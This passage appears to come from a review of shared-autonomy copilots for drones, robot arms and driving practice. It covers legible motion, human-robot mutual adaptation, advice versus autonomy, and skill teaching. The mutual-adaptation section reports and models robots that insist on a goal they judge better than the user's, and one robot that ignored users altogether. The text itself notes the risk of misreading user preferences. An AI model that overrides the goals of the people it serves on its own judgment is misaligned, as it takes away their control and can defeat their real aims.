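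Suppose a drone has two distant landing pads ahead, one 30 degrees to the left and one 30 degrees to the right, and the copilot has inferred that the user wants the left one. Flying 1 metre straight ahead brings the drone 0.87 metres closer to both pads, so it doesn't show which pad the copilot has inferred. Flying directly toward the left pad brings it 1 metre closer to that pad and 0.5 metres closer to the other. Flying 60 degrees to the left brings it 0.87 metres closer to the left pad and no closer to the right one. With β at 1, the legibility scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.87. The 60-degree turn is the clearest signal but makes 0.13 metres less progress than the direct route, so the copilot prefers it only if the weight on legibility is above about 0.37.

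Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction. Halfway through, the program paused and participants reported whether they felt the robot had understood them and which target they thought it had inferred. Without legible motion, they felt understood in 38% of trials and identified the inferred target in 54%, close to chance. Both figures rose to 96% with a medium weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the inferred target was the right one, so it is unclear how much more often people felt understood because the copilot's guesses were better.

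Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, their average joystick input fell by 27%, and their rating of how well they collaborated with the robot rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10, even though the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds compared with 9.9). In Javdani and colleagues' study, by contrast, hindsight optimisation made people faster but left them feeling less in control.

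In the simulation, the high weight on legibility made the robot seem more intuitive than the medium weight did, but ratings of collaboration were about the same (7.0 in both cases), and some people found the robot too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the copilot is confident but wrong. They warn that its mistake might be more obvious but also harder to override, because the copilot takes a larger share of control as its confidence rises.

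### When the copilot favours a different goal

Most copilots treat the user's goal as fixed and correct. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that can identify a better one. For example, a user clearing a table may steer toward the left bottle when the right one is easier to grasp. Some users will switch if the robot starts moving right, but others will insist on the left.

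The model represents this willingness as adaptability, the probability *q* that a user who recognises the robot's goal will adopt it instead of keeping their own. Users can't observe the robot's goal directly, so the model assumes they infer it from the robot's last few movements.

If reward depended only on which bottle the robot picked up, the robot would always ignore the user, since the joystick has no direct effect on the arm. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. Suppose the right bottle is worth 10, the left one is worth 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1. If *q* is 0.5 at each step, disagreement lasts two steps on average, so insisting on the right bottle earns about 8. If *q* is 0.1, disagreement lasts ten steps on average, provided the route is long enough, and insisting earns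 about 0. Giving way immediately earns 6, so the robot should insist with the first user and give way to the second.

The robot has to estimate *q* along with the goal. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to values of 0.8 and 0.2. It moves clearly to the right, but the user still wants the left bottle. A user with the higher value would resist like this 20% of the time and one with the lower value 80% of the time, so the probability of the lower value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the user resists for another step, it rises to 0.94.

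In an experiment with 51 people, this robot performed significantly better than one that followed the user's preference, and people still trusted it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that many users adapted to the robot. It also describes a robot that ignored the user and always went to the better goal. That robot achieved the best possible performance but lost users' trust.

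That robot's performance was perfect by definition, because the researchers had decided which goal was better. A copilot can't be sure of this when the user's reward function is unknown. The user might want the left bottle because it contains their medicine. If they give in, their later commands will point to the copilot's goal, and the copilot could wrongly treat those commands as evidence that the user preferred that goal.

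A copilot can also suggest an action and leave the decision to the user. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, separate three steps that other models often combine: someone proposes an action, someone else evaluates it, and the result determines what the machine does. Users carry out advice themselves if they accept it, while the robot carries out a proposal if the user authorises it. If the user rejects either, the user chooses another action. The closest-action rule reverses these roles, because the user proposes and the copilot evaluates.

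They give an example with three bridges. A short-sighted person would choose the first, for a value of 16.6, and an autonomous robot would choose the third, for about 120. The second is worth about 132, but it has an immediate cost that puts the person off. If the robot recommends the second bridge and the person accepts with probability ρ, the expected value is

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

This is about 126 if an attentive person accepts 95% of the time and 40 if a distracted person accepts 20% of the time. Advice beats full autonomy only when ρ is at least 0.90.

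The threshold depends heavily on whose values the calculation uses. The figure of 120 uses the robot's immediate reward, while the others use the person's, and the figure of 16.6 also gives future rewards much less weight. If every value used the person's immediate rewards and the robot's greater weight on future rewards, they would be 22.9 for the first bridge, 132 for the second and 84.8 for the third, and advice would beat autonomy when ρ is above 0.57. The example and the accompanying simulations involved no people, so they don't show how often users would accept advice. Asking the user for a decision would also be impractical in a game like Lunar Lander, where the copilot acts 50 times a second.

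### Help that leaves room to learn

A copilot that corrects every mistake may prevent the user from learning to avoid them. *Fake it till you make it* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2020) addresses this with a method called Stochastic Q Bumpers. According to Tan and colleagues, the method builds on Reddy and colleagues' copilot but also aims to improve the user's future performance.

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) object in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* that this work does not consider complex tasks in which people need to learn skills in a certain order. Their system, Z-COACH, uses a copilot to choose a skill and help the learner practise it. It looks for skills in the learner's zone of proximal development, the educational psychology term for what a person can do with help but not yet alone.

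To find them, it compares the learner's driving with and without help on each section of a racetrack:

Z(k) = Σ p(k, i) [score with help(i) − score alone(i)]

where p(k, i) is the probability that section *i* requires skill *k*. Suppose a learner's score on sections that need good throttle control rises from 5 to 8 with help, while on braking sections it rises only from 3 to 4. Braking is the weaker skill, but the system chooses the throttle because the learner seems readier to improve it.

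During practice, the copilot leaves the learner in full control of the input they are practising and takes an 80% share of every other control. Someone practising the throttle therefore feels the full effect of each press of the pedal while the copilot does most of the steering and braking. This arrangement preserves the feedback the learner needs, but a limit on the total number of interventions would rule it out.

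Fifty people with no racetrack experience took part in a driving-simulator study. The researchers used the first 20 to choose how strong the assistance should be when assessing a learner's skills. The other 30 drove several laps with and without assistance, then practised for five minutes, either alone or with the copilot. The table shows how much their unassisted driving changed between the first laps and the last.

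| Average change | Practised alone | Practised with Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Laps finished within three minutes | +7 percentage points | +28 percentage points |
| Lap time | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerkiness of the driving (change in jerk score) | +2.1 | −6.6 |

The differences between the groups were significant for all of these except the number of laps finished.

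The study doesn't show which part of Z-COACH caused the improvement. No group practised a randomly chosen skill with the same kind of help, so the benefit may have come from concentrating on one skill rather than from choosing the right one. The final laps also came soon after practice, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

Learners found this help significantly more challenging than the copilot that assisted with every control, but rated the two about equally helpful. One learner struggled with the steering exercise and felt no improvement while practicing, but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. A copilot that adjusted its help to keep this person comfortable might have ended the exercise too soon.
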